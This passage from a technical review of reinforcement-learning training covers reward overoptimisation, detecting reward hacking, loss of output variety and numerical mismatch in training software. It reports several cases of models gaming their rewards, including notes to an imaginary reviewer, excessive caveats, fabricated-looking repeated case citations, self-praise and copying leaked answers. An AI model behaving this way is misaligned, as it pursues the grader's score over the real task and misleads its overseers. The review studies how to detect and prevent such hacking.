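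Another option is to fix training length in advance according to how far the reward can be trusted. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a final reinforcement-learning stage of 1,700 updates in which DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only for the last 400. Its stated reason is that more updates with a learned preference reward may lead to reward hacking. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, whose rewards came from rules, for far longer. By the same reasoning, for tasks without a reliable reward, such as writing, it relied on human-annotated examples and limited reinforcement learning to "hundreds of steps".

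That stage still produced large gains. The score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of chat responses, rose from 62.1 to 87.6, and the score on ArenaHard, a similar test, rose from 75.6 to 92.3. The rating on Codeforces, which had fallen when DeepSeek saw its helpfulness reward being hacked, rose from 1,746 to 2,029. These figures cover all 1,700 updates, so they do not show what the last 400 contributed. The ArenaHard result is also not fully independent of the reward, because DeepSeek used ArenaHard's prompt format to produce the comparisons that trained its helpfulness reward model.

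The limit of 400 should not be copied to other runs, because it may be far too late for them. How far one update moves a policy depends on the learning rate, the batch and the reward. The video agent began to decline after about 30 updates, while the rubric-trained policies began to decline only after about 200.

### Rolling back a run

Developers can also resume training from an earlier checkpoint. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company did this in February 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, then one of its most capable models. After seeing signs of reward hacking, Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning and resumed from a checkpoint saved before the model learned the behaviour.

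One sign was that the model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in code comments and replies, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The habit had spread from training prompts that did mention one. Another sign was that the model kept adding more disclaimers and caveats to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty.

A habit such as writing notes to an imaginary reviewer can be easier to distinguish from noise than a two- or three-point drop in a score. If the notes appeared in none of 1,000 responses at one checkpoint and in 30 of 1,000 at a later one, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance. It is harder to show that a checkpoint is free of the habit. If 0.1% of responses contain it, a sample of 300 will contain no examples 74% of the time. Finding none in 300 responses rules out only rates above about 1%, at 95% confidence. Someone choosing a checkpoint to return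 to should therefore read a large sample or go back further than the first visible case.

Rolling back does not remove the cause. If the same rewards still favour a rare habit, training will make it common again, so Anthropic also changed the training environments (the tasks together with their graders) before resuming. It later found that the problem extended well beyond that run. In April, it froze changes to its production environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for faults such as reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration. It returned these to use only after fixing them.

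## Warning signs inside the training run

Notes to an imaginary reviewer are a warning sign that trainers can spot without a held-out test. They can compute other signs from the responses, scores and weights that a run already produces, sometimes after adding a few expensive grades. Moya and colleagues proved that a healthy run and a failing one can leave identical training records, so no such signal is certain to catch a decline. Each works only if some assumption about the task or the grader holds.

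### A legal model that stopped answering

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, logged several warning signs in a single run. They trained the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B for 476 updates on 16 kinds of yes-or-no legal question. The reward ignored whether the answer was right:

reward = 1.0 × citations + 0.7 × legal jargon + 0.3 × length

They measured each feature in standard deviations from the starting model's average and capped it at 3 in either direction. The prompt asked the model to end with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No". These are the results on 320 held-out questions, where a missing answer counts as wrong:

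| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.500 | 0.072 |
| Share of responses with a readable answer | 0.900 | 0.109 |
| Accuracy when there was an answer | 0.556 | 0.657 |
| Citations per response | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Length in words | 107 | 193 |
| Legal style score (0 to 1) | 0.836 | 0.982 |

Noise does not explain the 0.43 fall in accuracy, because the model went from right to wrong on 141 questions and from wrong to right on only 4. Nearly all of the fall comes from missing answer lines, but it is unclear why they went missing. In the second half of the run, responses averaged 250 tokens against a limit of 256, so the software may have cut off the last line. The policy may also have learned not to give a final answer. Sahoo and Shenk say testing the model with a higher limit would settle the question.

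These results don't show whether the trained model's legal reasoning got worse. The accuracy of 0.657 is based on about 35 answers. On a separate set of 84 questions, the model answered only five and got one right.

This was one run with one random seed. Its reward was much cruder than most, but that makes it easy to see what each warning sign responds to.

### KL divergence

Training software estimates KL divergence from sampled responses because it cannot sum over every possible response. Averaging the log probability ratio over a small batch gives a noisy estimate, which can be negative even though the true divergence never is.

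Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, averaged half the square of that logarithm instead. This estimate cannot be negative, but it is accurate only while the policy has barely changed. If the logarithms follow a normal distribution, the estimate for a true divergence of K is K + K²/2, which gives 0.105 for 0.1 nats and 60 for 10 nats. A KL limit that worked in one run can therefore be meaningless in another that uses a different estimate.

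KL is good at catching abrupt changes, such as the jump when a policy switched to blank responses. It gave much less warning at the start of the legal run:

| Update | KL (nats) | Accuracy on 84 questions | Style score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.0009 | 0.500 | 0.890 |
| 30 | 0.0020 | 0.440 | 0.916 |
| 45 | 0.0073 | 0.333 | 0.937 |

These KL values are tiny. They may be averages per token, in which case 0.0073 would be about 1.5 nats for a 200-token response. KL rose almost eightfold, but it also rises in healthy runs, and a trainer couldn't tell from these values that accuracy was falling.

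The accuracy figures are weak evidence too. The policy got 42 questions right at update 15 and 28 at update 45, a fall of 2.2 standard errors if we treat the two scores as independent. The fall from update 15 to update 30 is less than one standard error. All three checkpoints come from the first tenth of the run, so they show little of the curve that Gao and colleagues measured, and Sahoo and Shenk do not try to fit it.

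### Length and stock phrases

Average response length is easy to record, and in the legal run it rose from 136 tokens at update 5 to nearly the limit. But length, like step count, can rise or fall when a policy exploits its reward, and it can also rise because the answers are improving. The share of responses with a readable answer would have been a better warning sign in this run. It fell by 79 percentage points, and it can be computed without knowing the right answers.

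Sahoo and Shenk designed the style score to detect this kind of exploit, but it mostly measured length. By their formula, a response with a typical number of citations and legal terms scores 0.90 at 107 words and 0.99 at 193. The score was already high before training, so it had almost no room to rise. They conclude that a diagnostic should not be built from the same features as the reward.

Their citation check failed for a different reason. It tested whether a case name had the right form. All 12 names they extracted from the trained model's responses to the 84 questions passed, and five of them were the same name, "Boxx v. Long".

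Repetition of that kind is a useful signal on its own. A trainer can measure it by counting how often a phrase or layout appears at an early checkpoint and at a late one, especially among high-scoring responses. In some cases the repetition is obvious without counting. When Coste and colleagues asked a policy trained against a single reward model for the airport closest to Seattle, it named the right one and then repeated, sentence after sentence, that the airport was a major hub.

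In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known faults in a reward to study how reward hacking starts. An ordinary judge scored each response, and a second judge added 0.5 if it found a chosen feature: particular words, a particular layout, phrases of blessing, or self-praise. They trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on instruction-following and health questions. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs.

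They date the onset of hacking to the point where two things have both passed a threshold: the gap between the rewards with and without the bonus, and the feature's frequency among high-scoring responses. They could predict the order of the onsets from the first 60 updates by using an odds ratio. This divides the odds that a successful response contains the feature by the odds that an unsuccessful one does, so 1 means no association:

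| Task | Feature | Odds ratio in the first 60 updates | Onset (update) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | Layout | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Health | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

The likely explanation is that training reinforces everything in a successful response, so a feature that tends to accompany success becomes more common too. The pattern held on both tasks and with larger and smaller bonuses, though in only six runs. A trainer could compute the same ratio for any feature they already suspect, but it would not show whether the judge overrates that feature.

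Finding an unknown habit is harder. Wang, Hao and colleagues tested language-model monitors that read responses from one update at a time. The monitors missed the hacking in all three health runs, and showing them the scores did not help. A single self-praising response may look normal, and the habit becomes obvious only when a reader compares early responses with late ones.

An AI agent that made such comparisons and could run its own counts found the hacking in all six runs and dated it to within 20 updates on average. General-purpose coding agents also found it every time, but their dates were off by 33 to 70 updates on average. Because all six runs contained hacking, the test measures how accurately a detector dates the problem but can't measure how often it raises a false alarm.

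### Correlation with a better grader

A trainer who has gold scores for some responses can calculate their correlation with the proxy scores for the same responses. According to the covariance rule, training on the proxy should improve quality as long as this correlation is positive.

In the legal run, Sahoo and Shenk computed the correlation over a rolling window of 128 responses. It ended at −0.020, which is indistinguishable from zero given a standard error of about 0.09 for 128 independent responses. But it had stayed near zero for the whole run, so it showed that the reward was only weakly related to correctness but not when accuracy collapsed.

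The choice of gold score made the decline harder to detect. Sahoo and Shenk gave +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer. On the 320 held-out questions, the average score would be 0.10 before training and 0.035 afterwards. This score hardly changes when a policy that was guessing stops answering, even though accuracy falls by 0.43.

They also tracked a "regret gap", the gain in proxy score minus a rescaled gain in gold score. It reached 1.10 by the end of the run. They set the scale by assuming that the two scores moved together during the first tenth of the run, when accuracy on the 84 questions seemed to be falling.

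Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, used correlation more carefully. They trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, to plan experiments in AI alignment research. In each case the proxy grader was based on the same model as the policy, and a stronger Claude model stood in for a human expert. They describe two statistics for judging a proxy:

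- the correlation between the proxy's and the expert's advantages for responses to the same prompt, averaged over prompts
- the correlation between their raw scores, with all prompts pooled together

The pooled and within-prompt correlations can have opposite signs. Suppose a model writes two stories for a prompt about the sea, which the proxy scores 0.8 and 0.9 and the expert scores 0.9 and 0.8. It writes two more for a prompt about tax, which the proxy scores 0.2 and 0.3 and the expert scores 0.3 and 0.2. The pooled correlation is 0.95 because the proxy and the expert both score the sea stories higher, but the correlation within each prompt is −1. GRPO compares only responses to the same prompt, so training on this proxy would make the stories worse on both topics. Ye and Benton relied mainly on the pooled correlation.

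Measuring how well a proxy correlates with expert judgement takes many expert grades. For independent responses, the standard error of a weak correlation is roughly 1/√n, or 0.10 for 100 responses and 0.03 for 1,000. Ye and Benton compared grading prompts whose correlations differed by around 0.1, and needed on the order of 1,000 expert grades to measure a correlation cleanly. In their experiments with prompted graders, they used most of the expert grades to choose between proxies and check for overoptimisation.

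The correlation between the proxy's scores and the expert's was a fair guide for comparing proxies of the same kind. Rubrics that agreed better with the expert at the start usually led to better policies. The correlation was less reliable for comparing different kinds, because proxies that learned from a few graded examples in the prompt could agree well with the expert and still be overoptimised sooner than rubrics. It fell during training, and tended to fall faster for proxies that were easier to exploit. In some later rounds it was positive while the expert's score was dropping.

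Ye and Benton also used gradients to predict how much each update should change the expert's score. The vast majority of these predictions were gains, even while the score was falling. At one sharp drop, near update 560, the method correctly predicted a decline but greatly underestimated its size. Ye and Benton suggest that policies improve gradually but can collapse suddenly into incoherent or overlong text. The covariance rule is exact only for infinitely small changes, so it is a poor guide to a sudden collapse.

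Trait selection decomposition concerns behaviour instead of quality. Apollo Research introduced it in December 2026 with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. It measures how much different training pressures contribute to making a trait more common, so that developers can change the pressure responsible for a bad trait.

### What refreshing the reward model did

Gao and colleagues deduced that periodically refitting the reward model to new comparisons should help, but they did not test it. Ye and Benton did something close to this. Every few hundred updates, they collected expert grades on the policy's latest responses and trained the proxy on them. As a benchmark, they trained another policy directly on the expert's scores, which raised its stories by 39 points out of 100. The last column shows how much of that gain each method achieved:

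| Proxy for short stories | Expert grades at the start | Expert grades per refresh | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on full reviews | 20,000 | 10,000, every 800 updates | 100% |
| Trained on full reviews | 9,000 | 4,500, every 500 updates | About 80% |
| Trained on full reviews | 3,000 | 1,500, every 500 updates | About 80% |
| Given new rubrics | About 3,000 over the whole run | | Up to 35% |
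| Never changed | None | None | 8% |

In the first three rows, the proxy learned to write out the expert's critique before giving a score. Ye and Benton trained another proxy on as much data as in the first row but gave it only the scores. The policy overoptimised this scalar reward model within 200 updates of every refresh. Each refresh sharply raised the proxy's correlation with the expert, but the correlation and the expert's score both then fell again. A high correlation straight after a refresh is therefore a poor guide to how long the proxy will stay reliable.

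Another experiment supports this conclusion. Ye and Benton used the proxy from each successive refresh to train a new policy from the beginning. All the proxies agreed with the expert about equally well on responses close to the starting model's. After several hundred updates, the later proxies agreed better. The policies trained with the second and third proxies achieved the full gain, but the policy trained with the first, which was based only on the starting model's responses, did not. To find out how robust a proxy is, a trainer therefore needs expert grades on responses from a policy that has already moved away from the starting model.

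New rubrics helped much less, bringing little further improvement after the first refresh. Ye and Benton also found it hard to repair a policy once it had overoptimised. With Claude Haiku 4.5, new rubrics did no better than the original proxy, while training on full reviews achieved the whole gain. These results come from one or two runs per method, and the expert was a language model, which is more consistent than people would be.

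### Disagreement among reward models

Another signal is the variance in the scores that several reward models give the same response. The scores should be close for responses like those in the reward models' training data and diverge for unfamiliar ones.

Coste and colleagues were the first to study this in language models, in 2023. They trained five reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds, and used a much larger model as the gold standard. When they trained a policy on the average of the five scores, the variance among the scores rose almost threefold during the run.

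They also built the disagreement into the reward in two ways. One is to use the lowest score. The other is

reward = mean − λ × variance

Suppose four reward models give a response 1 and the fifth gives it 6, while all five give another response 1.8. The first response ranks higher by mean score, 2 to 1.8, but the second ranks higher by lowest score, 1.8 to 1. The second also ranks higher if the reward is the mean minus λ times the variance. The first response's variance is 4, so with λ = 0.5 its reward is 2 − 0.5 × 4 = 0, while the second's is still 1.8 because its scores are all the same.

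Both methods reduced overoptimisation but did not remove it. Adding a small KL penalty removed it without noticeably lowering the gold score. With a single reward model, Coste and colleagues needed a penalty 20 times as large, which lowered the final gold score considerably. Most of their reward models had 44 million parameters and their policy had 1.4 billion, so the experiments are small by current standards.

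They also found that a reward model's validation loss did not predict how well it would withstand optimisation. In one set of five models with the same size and training data, the model with the highest loss was the one that best-of-n sampling did not overoptimise, though the losses differed only slightly. The result is consistent with Gao and colleagues' finding that more data helps, but it means that a trainer can't use validation loss to pick the safest of several similar reward models.

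An ensemble misses any error that all its members share, just as the second reward model that Bai and colleagues used misses any error it shares with the first. Eisenstein and colleagues say in the title of a 2024 paper, cited by Wang, Hao and colleagues, that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate" reward hacking. Ye and Benton's rubric-based proxy was an ensemble of the three best grading prompts, and the policy still overoptimised it. All three prompts used the same underlying model, which may have limited how much their errors differed.

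### Reasoning effort and gradients

Some hacks leave no obvious trace in the text. If a prompt happens to contain the answer, for instance disguised as a problem number, a policy can copy it and write plausible reasoning to support it.

*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) detects cheating by measuring how much of its reasoning a model needs to earn its reward. The method cuts the reasoning off at various points, makes the model answer immediately, and plots the average reward against the fraction of reasoning kept. An honest solution might earn 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 1 after 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the reasoning, which gives an area under the curve of 0.40. A copied answer might earn 0.8, 0.9, 1, 1 and 1 at the same points, for an area of 0.95.

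The paper reports that this method outperformed monitors that read the model's reasoning, beating a 72-billion-parameter monitor by more than 65% on maths and a 32-billion-parameter one by more than 30% on code. But an easy question can also produce a large area, because even an honest model needs little reasoning to answer it.

Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, look at the weights instead. For each response, they compute the gradient that would make it more likely, taken over a small set of weights added to five layers of the model. They compress each gradient to a short vector of fixed length and sort the vectors into two clusters. A reviewer, which in their experiments was a strong language model, then reads the 16 responses nearest the centre of each cluster and decides which cluster contains the hacks.

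To check the results on maths and code, the researchers replaced the correct hint in the prompt with an incorrect one. They counted a response as a hack if it was right with the correct hint but wrong with the incorrect one. For multiple-choice logic puzzles, where the policy could score by guessing, GPT-5 judged whether the reasoning was sound.

Gradient fingerprints detected reward hacks with an F1 score of about 80% on code and logic. F1 combines the share of flagged responses that are hacks with the share of hacks that the method flags. Reasoning effort scored about 60% on both, and a monitor that read the text scored about 10% on code and 40% on logic. On maths, the fingerprints worked from the earliest checkpoints, when reasoning effort scored at most 53% and the text monitor at most 43%.

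The fingerprints became less accurate once more than 90% of responses were hacks, because the clustering method tends to form groups of similar size. A trainer who first tries the method on a badly hacked policy could therefore get a misleading result. The method also takes more work than counting words, because it requires computing extra gradients.

### When training acts on the signal

A warning sign is less informative once training rewards or penalises it. When Coste and colleagues trained reward models on data with a quarter of the labels wrong and subtracted the variance of their scores from the reward, disagreement between the models rose by only about 20% during the run, compared with about 2.5 times when they used the plain average. The variance penalty also improved the gold scores. But policies trained this way could still overoptimise without a KL penalty, so low disagreement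 no longer ruled out overoptimisation.

Wang, Pham and colleagues used their fingerprints to select training responses, and this reduced hacking and improved performance on the real task. The result shows that acting on a signal can help, but not that the signal would stay accurate through many rounds of selection, since each round favours hacks that the signal misses.

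## Late declines that the reward does not cause

Fixing the reward does not stop a decline that has another cause. A policy that receives only correct rewards can still lose variety in its outputs or forget skills that the reward never tests. The training software can also compute the policy's updates incorrectly.

### Pass@k and the loss of variety

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If a policy solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, then

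pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A benchmark score is an average over problems. If a policy solves each of two problems 30% of the time, its pass@1 is 0.30 and its pass@8 is 1 − 0.7⁸ = 0.94. If more training makes it always solve one problem and never solve the other, pass@1 rises to 0.50 but pass@8 falls to 0.50. Someone who samples eight programs and keeps whichever passes the tests is then worse off, although someone who samples only once is better off.

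When k is large, a small change in p, the probability that a single sample is correct, can change pass@k a lot. If p falls from 2% to 0.2% on a problem, pass@1 drops by 1.8 percentage points, while pass@256 drops from 99% to 40%.

To estimate pass@k, researchers usually draw N responses, count the c correct ones, and work out the chance that a random k of the N would include a success:

1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k)

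where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 3 correct responses out of 10, pass@2 is 1 − 21/45 = 0.53. Putting 0.3 into the first formula gives 0.51, and that shortcut is too low on average.

Correct rewards can reduce variety because training reinforces only the responses that the policy samples. A sound method that appears in 2% of responses is missing from 85% of groups of eight. When a more common method succeeds in such a group, the update makes that method more likely and takes probability from the others, including the rare one. This does no harm on that problem, since p includes correct responses by any method. Any drop in pass@k must come from other problems, where the common method fails and the rare one would have worked.

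The run by Chen and colleagues described earlier, which lost variety between the fifth pass and the twentieth, had already lost some before then. Adding the untrained model to the averages on the two harder maths benchmarks, OlympiadBench and MinervaMath, shows this (in per cent):

| Passes through the training data | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.5 | 79.7 |
| 5 | 37.3 | 75.2 |
| 20 | 37.7 | 70.6 |

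About half the loss in pass@256 came after pass@1 had stopped improving. By then most of the training went on problems the policy had nearly mastered. The share of the training weight on problems with seven or eight successes out of eight rose from 16.0% to 64.3%. In GRPO, a group with eight successes doesn't change the model's weights, but this run compared rewards with a running average, so even those groups changed them. GRPO also lost variety. Its pass@256 on the 2025 AIME was 46.7%, against 53.3% for the untrained model, but that is a difference of only two problems.

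Chen and colleagues trained separate models on problems grouped by how many of eight rollouts succeeded, to find out which updates did the harm. Training only on problems with no successes raised pass@256 above the untrained model's on the harder benchmarks. Training on problems with more successes could lower it, and the declines grew with the success rate. The no-success groups had no correct answers to reinforce, so their updates could only make wrong answers less likely.

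Their remedy weights each problem by how much pass@k could still rise with further success on it, and skips problems with four or more successes out of eight. On OlympiadBench it kept pass@256 at the untrained model's 78.5%, while ordinary training reduced it to 68.7%. Preserving variety came with a lower pass@1, 37.1% compared with 39.6% for GRPO. These results come from one run per method.

### Entropy

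Entropy measures how uncertain the policy is about its next token:

entropy = −Σ p × ln p

Entropy is 0.69 nats when two tokens are equally likely, 0.33 when the split is 90:10, and zero when one token is certain. Trainers average it over the tokens in sampled responses. They don't need correct answers to compute it, so it is much easier to measure than pass@k.

Under the replicator equation used earlier, entropy falls at a rate equal to the covariance of reward and log probability. With a reward of 1 for the right token and 0 for the wrong one, entropy falls at a rate of 0.20 if the 90% token is right and rises at the same rate if the 10% token is right. Training therefore lowers entropy whenever it mostly reinforces what the policy already favours.

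Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 models on maths and programming and found that validation performance R followed entropy H closely:

R = −a × exp(H) + b

where a and b are constants that they fitted for each model and dataset. At zero entropy, R reaches its ceiling of b − a. With a = 0.15 and b = 0.60, performance is 0.19 at an entropy of 1, 0.43 at 0.1 and 0.45 at zero, so a policy with an entropy of 0.1 has almost nothing left to gain. On average, 73% of the entropy loss and 76% of the performance gain came in the first 200 of 2,400 updates. For one family of models, a curve fitted to the first 36 steps predicted the next 200 with a typical error of about one percentage point.

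This formula predicts a plateau in single-try performance, not a decline. It may not hold in other setups. Cui and colleagues used no entropy bonus or KL penalty in their main runs, and they say that work with other models or with off-policy data has found different patterns.

Entropy is also an incomplete measure of variety, because a policy can vary its wording while using the same method every time. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) raised the sampling temperature of a trained model until its entropy matched the untrained model's. Pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the untrained model's. A falling entropy curve is a reason to measure pass@k, but can't replace that measurement. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that entropy falls faster on prompts like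 those in training than on other prompts, so the choice of prompts affects the curve. It also links severe entropy loss to poor calibration, which makes the model's confidence a worse guide to whether it is right.

### Does training add abilities or sharpen old ones?

Yue and colleagues set off a dispute about what reinforcement learning with verifiers does to a model. They compared trained models with their starting models in maths, programming and visual reasoning, allowing k attempts at each problem. The trained models solved more problems when k was small, but the starting models solved more when k was large. On MinervaMath, a 32-billion-parameter starting model was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at k = 128. On the 2024 AIME, a starting model could solve nearly all the problems that its trained version could. They concluded that training makes a model more reliable on problems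 it could already solve and adds no fundamentally new reasoning.

Luck is a poor explanation for the right answers a model finds when it has hundreds of attempts. Yue and colleagues read the untrained model's solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems it had solved, and 24 of the 25 problems had at least one sound solution. Luck is even less likely to explain programs that pass a full set of tests.

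Chen and colleagues object that an average can hide new abilities. They followed problems that the untrained model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable early in training, but the average still fell because the model stopped solving a larger number of other problems. Some of these changes are noise, since a model with a small chance of success may have been unlucky the first time. Chen and colleagues calculate that if nothing has changed and two batches of 256 attempts contain five successes in total, all five will land in the second batch about 3% of the time. Five new successes on a problem are therefore fairly good evidence of a new ability, but a single one is no evidence.

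The maze results in *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) are harder to explain as sharpening. Before this training, the vision-language model never solved the harder mazes in up to 512 attempts, and afterward it solved about 10% of mazes with two turns. The gains disappeared on much longer mazes.

Two other replies are less decisive. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes that early training narrows the range of problems a model can solve and prolonged training widens it. In the run by Chen and colleagues, that range kept narrowing for all 20 passes, but these amounted to only 140 updates, so the run hardly tests the claim about prolonged training. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports gains in both pass@1 and pass@256 when a teacher guides the model through problems at the edge of its ability.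 This is useful to trainers, but Yue and colleagues had already found that a model can learn new reasoning from a stronger teacher.

The evidence suggests that ordinary runs on maths mostly sharpen abilities the model already has, and that they can add some abilities while losing more. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) proposes that training helps when the policy's most common answer is right, and does harm when the policy produces the right answer, but less often than a wrong one. Its experiments cover one model family and two maths benchmarks.

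### When the sampler and the trainer disagree

Most training systems use one program to sample rollouts and another to compute updates, because the two jobs need different optimisations. Both programs load the same weights, but they add numbers in different orders and round them at different points, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. The policy that generates the responses therefore differs slightly from the policy that the trainer is updating.

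Small errors can add up over a long response. If the trainer's log probability is too high by 0.001 on each of 8,000 tokens, its probability for the whole response is too high by a factor of e⁸, or about 3,000. If the errors are the same size but random in sign, the typical factor is only 1.09. *LongCat-Next* (2026) reports that even a single token was often enough to trigger the collapse of a sequence when the sampler gave it a probability above 0.4 and the trainer gave it about 0.01.

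*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) provides the cleanest evidence that this mismatch can ruin a run. It compared an ordinary sampler with one that reproduces the trainer's probabilities exactly, using the same reward for both. With the ordinary sampler, a 30-billion-parameter model improved until update 280. Its training reward then fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and its reward on 2024 AIME problems fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With the exact sampler, the training reward reached 0.753 and the AIME reward reached 0.534.

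The decline can be slow and irregular, as it was in a smaller model trained with GRPO. Its reward stayed near 0.93 with the exact sampler, but with the ordinary sampler and a trainer that recomputed the old probabilities, it fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over 650 updates, partly recovered, and dropped to nearly zero around update 1,665. Runs with two other seeds supported the same conclusion. Estimates of the KL divergence between the current policy and the policy that sampled the rollouts stayed almost flat for the first 700 updates, so they did not reveal the start of the decline.

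Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, attribute late collapse to the number format. In BF16, the usual 16-bit format, the next number after 1 is 1.0078. FP16 has a smaller range but finer steps, and its next number after 1 is 1.00098. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 maths problems that it already solved between 20% and 80% of the time, so a sound method should have got close to 100%. GRPO in BF16 peaked at 73% in one software package and 84% in another, then collapsed. Training in FP16 reached 99%. The untrained model scored much the same in both formats, so evaluating it would not have revealed the problem.

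FP16 does not solve the problem in every model. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, studied mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many sub-networks. A tiny rounding difference can change which sub-networks handle a token, and then the probabilities differ greatly.

The usual repair is to multiply each token's update by the ratio of the trainer's probability to the sampler's. A few ratios are enormous, so most methods cap them. Yu and colleagues show that the ratio equals

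p + (1 − p) × exp(ε)

where p is the trainer's probability for the token and ε is the gap between the two programs in log-odds. If exp(ε) is 3, the ratio is 1.2 for a token with p = 0.9 and 2.8 for one with p = 0.1. A fixed cap therefore falls mostly on unlikely tokens, even when the two programs disagree equally about all of them. Yu and colleagues set the cap at 1 + 2.3 × (1 − p), with a small adjustment for tokens very close to certain.

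They trained on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and averaged three runs per method. These are some of the results for Qwen1.5-MoE, in per cent:

| Training | GSM8K | MATH500 | Average of five maths benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.5 | 21.2 | 28.9 |
| No correction | 61.2 | 21.3 | 31.0 |
| FP16 | 60.0 | 22.7 | 31.0 |
| GSPO (one ratio per response) | 60.1 | 17.5 | 28.9 |
| Uncapped ratio | 63.2 | 22.0 | 32.5 |
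| Cap that depends on p | 67.9 | 24.5 | 34.8 |
| Fixed cap of 1.13 | 15.0 | 5.7 | 8.9 |

FP16 did not change the average. The fixed cap in the last row shows that a badly chosen correction can be far worse than none, even when it alters about as many tokens as the successful one.

*Beyond Precision* (2026) treats the mismatch as an optimisation problem instead. In its experiments, the mismatch began to grow at around step 300, just as validation accuracy collapsed, and it proposes lowering the learning rate. The two explanations are compatible, because rounding introduces errors into the updates and the learning rate determines how far those errors move the weights.

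A trainer can look for this fault by running the same sampled tokens through both programs and recording the differences. The largest difference matters more than the average, which stayed small even in failing runs. Qi and colleagues found that the mismatch grew before every collapse they saw. Training reward also falls when this fault occurs, whereas in overoptimisation it keeps rising or stays flat. In Tan's second Dafny run, described earlier, training and held-out reward fell together. A numerical fault would produce that pattern, though Tan's results don't show whether there was one.

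### Skills that the reward never tests

All of a model's skills share the same weights, so an update that improves its maths may also change its French slightly. If the run rewards only maths, no later reward will correct that change. A decline in French will not show up in the training reward or in a gold score on maths prompts.

In the GSPO row of the table above, accuracy rose by 4.6 points on GSM8K, the training task, and fell by 3.7 on MATH500, while the five-benchmark average stayed at 28.9%. The way the software computed the updates is a likelier cause of the MATH500 drop than the GSM8K training itself, because the same model trained on the same problems gained on both benchmarks with the cap that depends on p. Two other models showed the same pattern. Without correction, MATH500 accuracy fell from 25.4% to 23.5% for one and from 74.0% to 72.4% for the other. With the cap that depends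 on p, it rose to 26.5% and 75.0%. These differences amount to a few problems in 500, and because MATH500 is close to the training task, the results give little evidence about more distant skills.

Reinforcement learning can reach the same accuracy as supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate fixed examples, while changing the model less, and this is a reason to expect it to cause less forgetting. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in its own style 20% of the time, correctly in a textbook's style 1% of the time, and wrongly otherwise. Reinforcement learning under the replicator equation removes the wrong answers and keeps the ratio of the two styles, which results in a KL divergence from the original model of ln(1/0.21) = 1.6 nats. Training the model to imitate the textbook until it always writes in that style also removes the wrong answers, but the divergence is ln(1/0.01)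 = 4.6 nats.

That argument is weaker than a measurement, because KL divergence on the training prompts is a poor guide to how the model has changed on other prompts. Yue and colleagues compared the two kinds of training by including a model trained to imitate a stronger model's solutions. It beat the base model at every k, while the model trained by reinforcement learning fell behind the base model at large k. They tested only maths, so their result shows what each method adds but doesn't measure forgetting on other tasks. A direct test of forgetting would train copies of one model both ways until they scored the same on the new task, then compare them on tasks that neither kind of training covered.

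A trainer can detect forgetting by giving the starting model and each checkpoint the same tests of skills unrelated to the training task, and reporting each skill separately.

### Separating the causes

Four checks, starting with the cheapest, can separate these declines from overoptimisation:

1. **Rescore saved checkpoints.** Sample responses to the same held-out prompts from the peak checkpoint and a late one, and have both the training grader and the gold grader mark them. If the training grader's score rises while the gold score falls, the reward is the main suspect, and Verma recommends looking first at its separate components. If both scores fall, check the numerics.
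2. **Measure pass@k on the same checkpoints.** If pass@1 holds steady and pass@k falls, the policy has lost variety. Run the tests of unrelated skills at this stage too.
3. **Rerun from the peak with only the reward changed.** A gold judge that costs too much for a whole run may be affordable for the hundred updates after the peak. Zhao and colleagues' restart of the video agent from update 20, described earlier, was a test of this kind.
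4. **Rerun from the peak with only the numerics changed.** An exact sampler is the best choice. Sampling in 32-bit precision is an alternative. It stabilised a BF16 run for Qi and colleagues but was nearly three times slower.

The reruns should restore the optimiser's state as well as the weights. They also need a control rerun with no changes, because a decline that does not recur may have happened by chance in the first run. Lowering the learning rate does not isolate numerical problems, because it also slows reward hacking and forgetting.

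Each cause should leave a different pattern:

| Cause | Training reward | Gold score, one try | Pass@k | Unrelated skills | Change that should stop the decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
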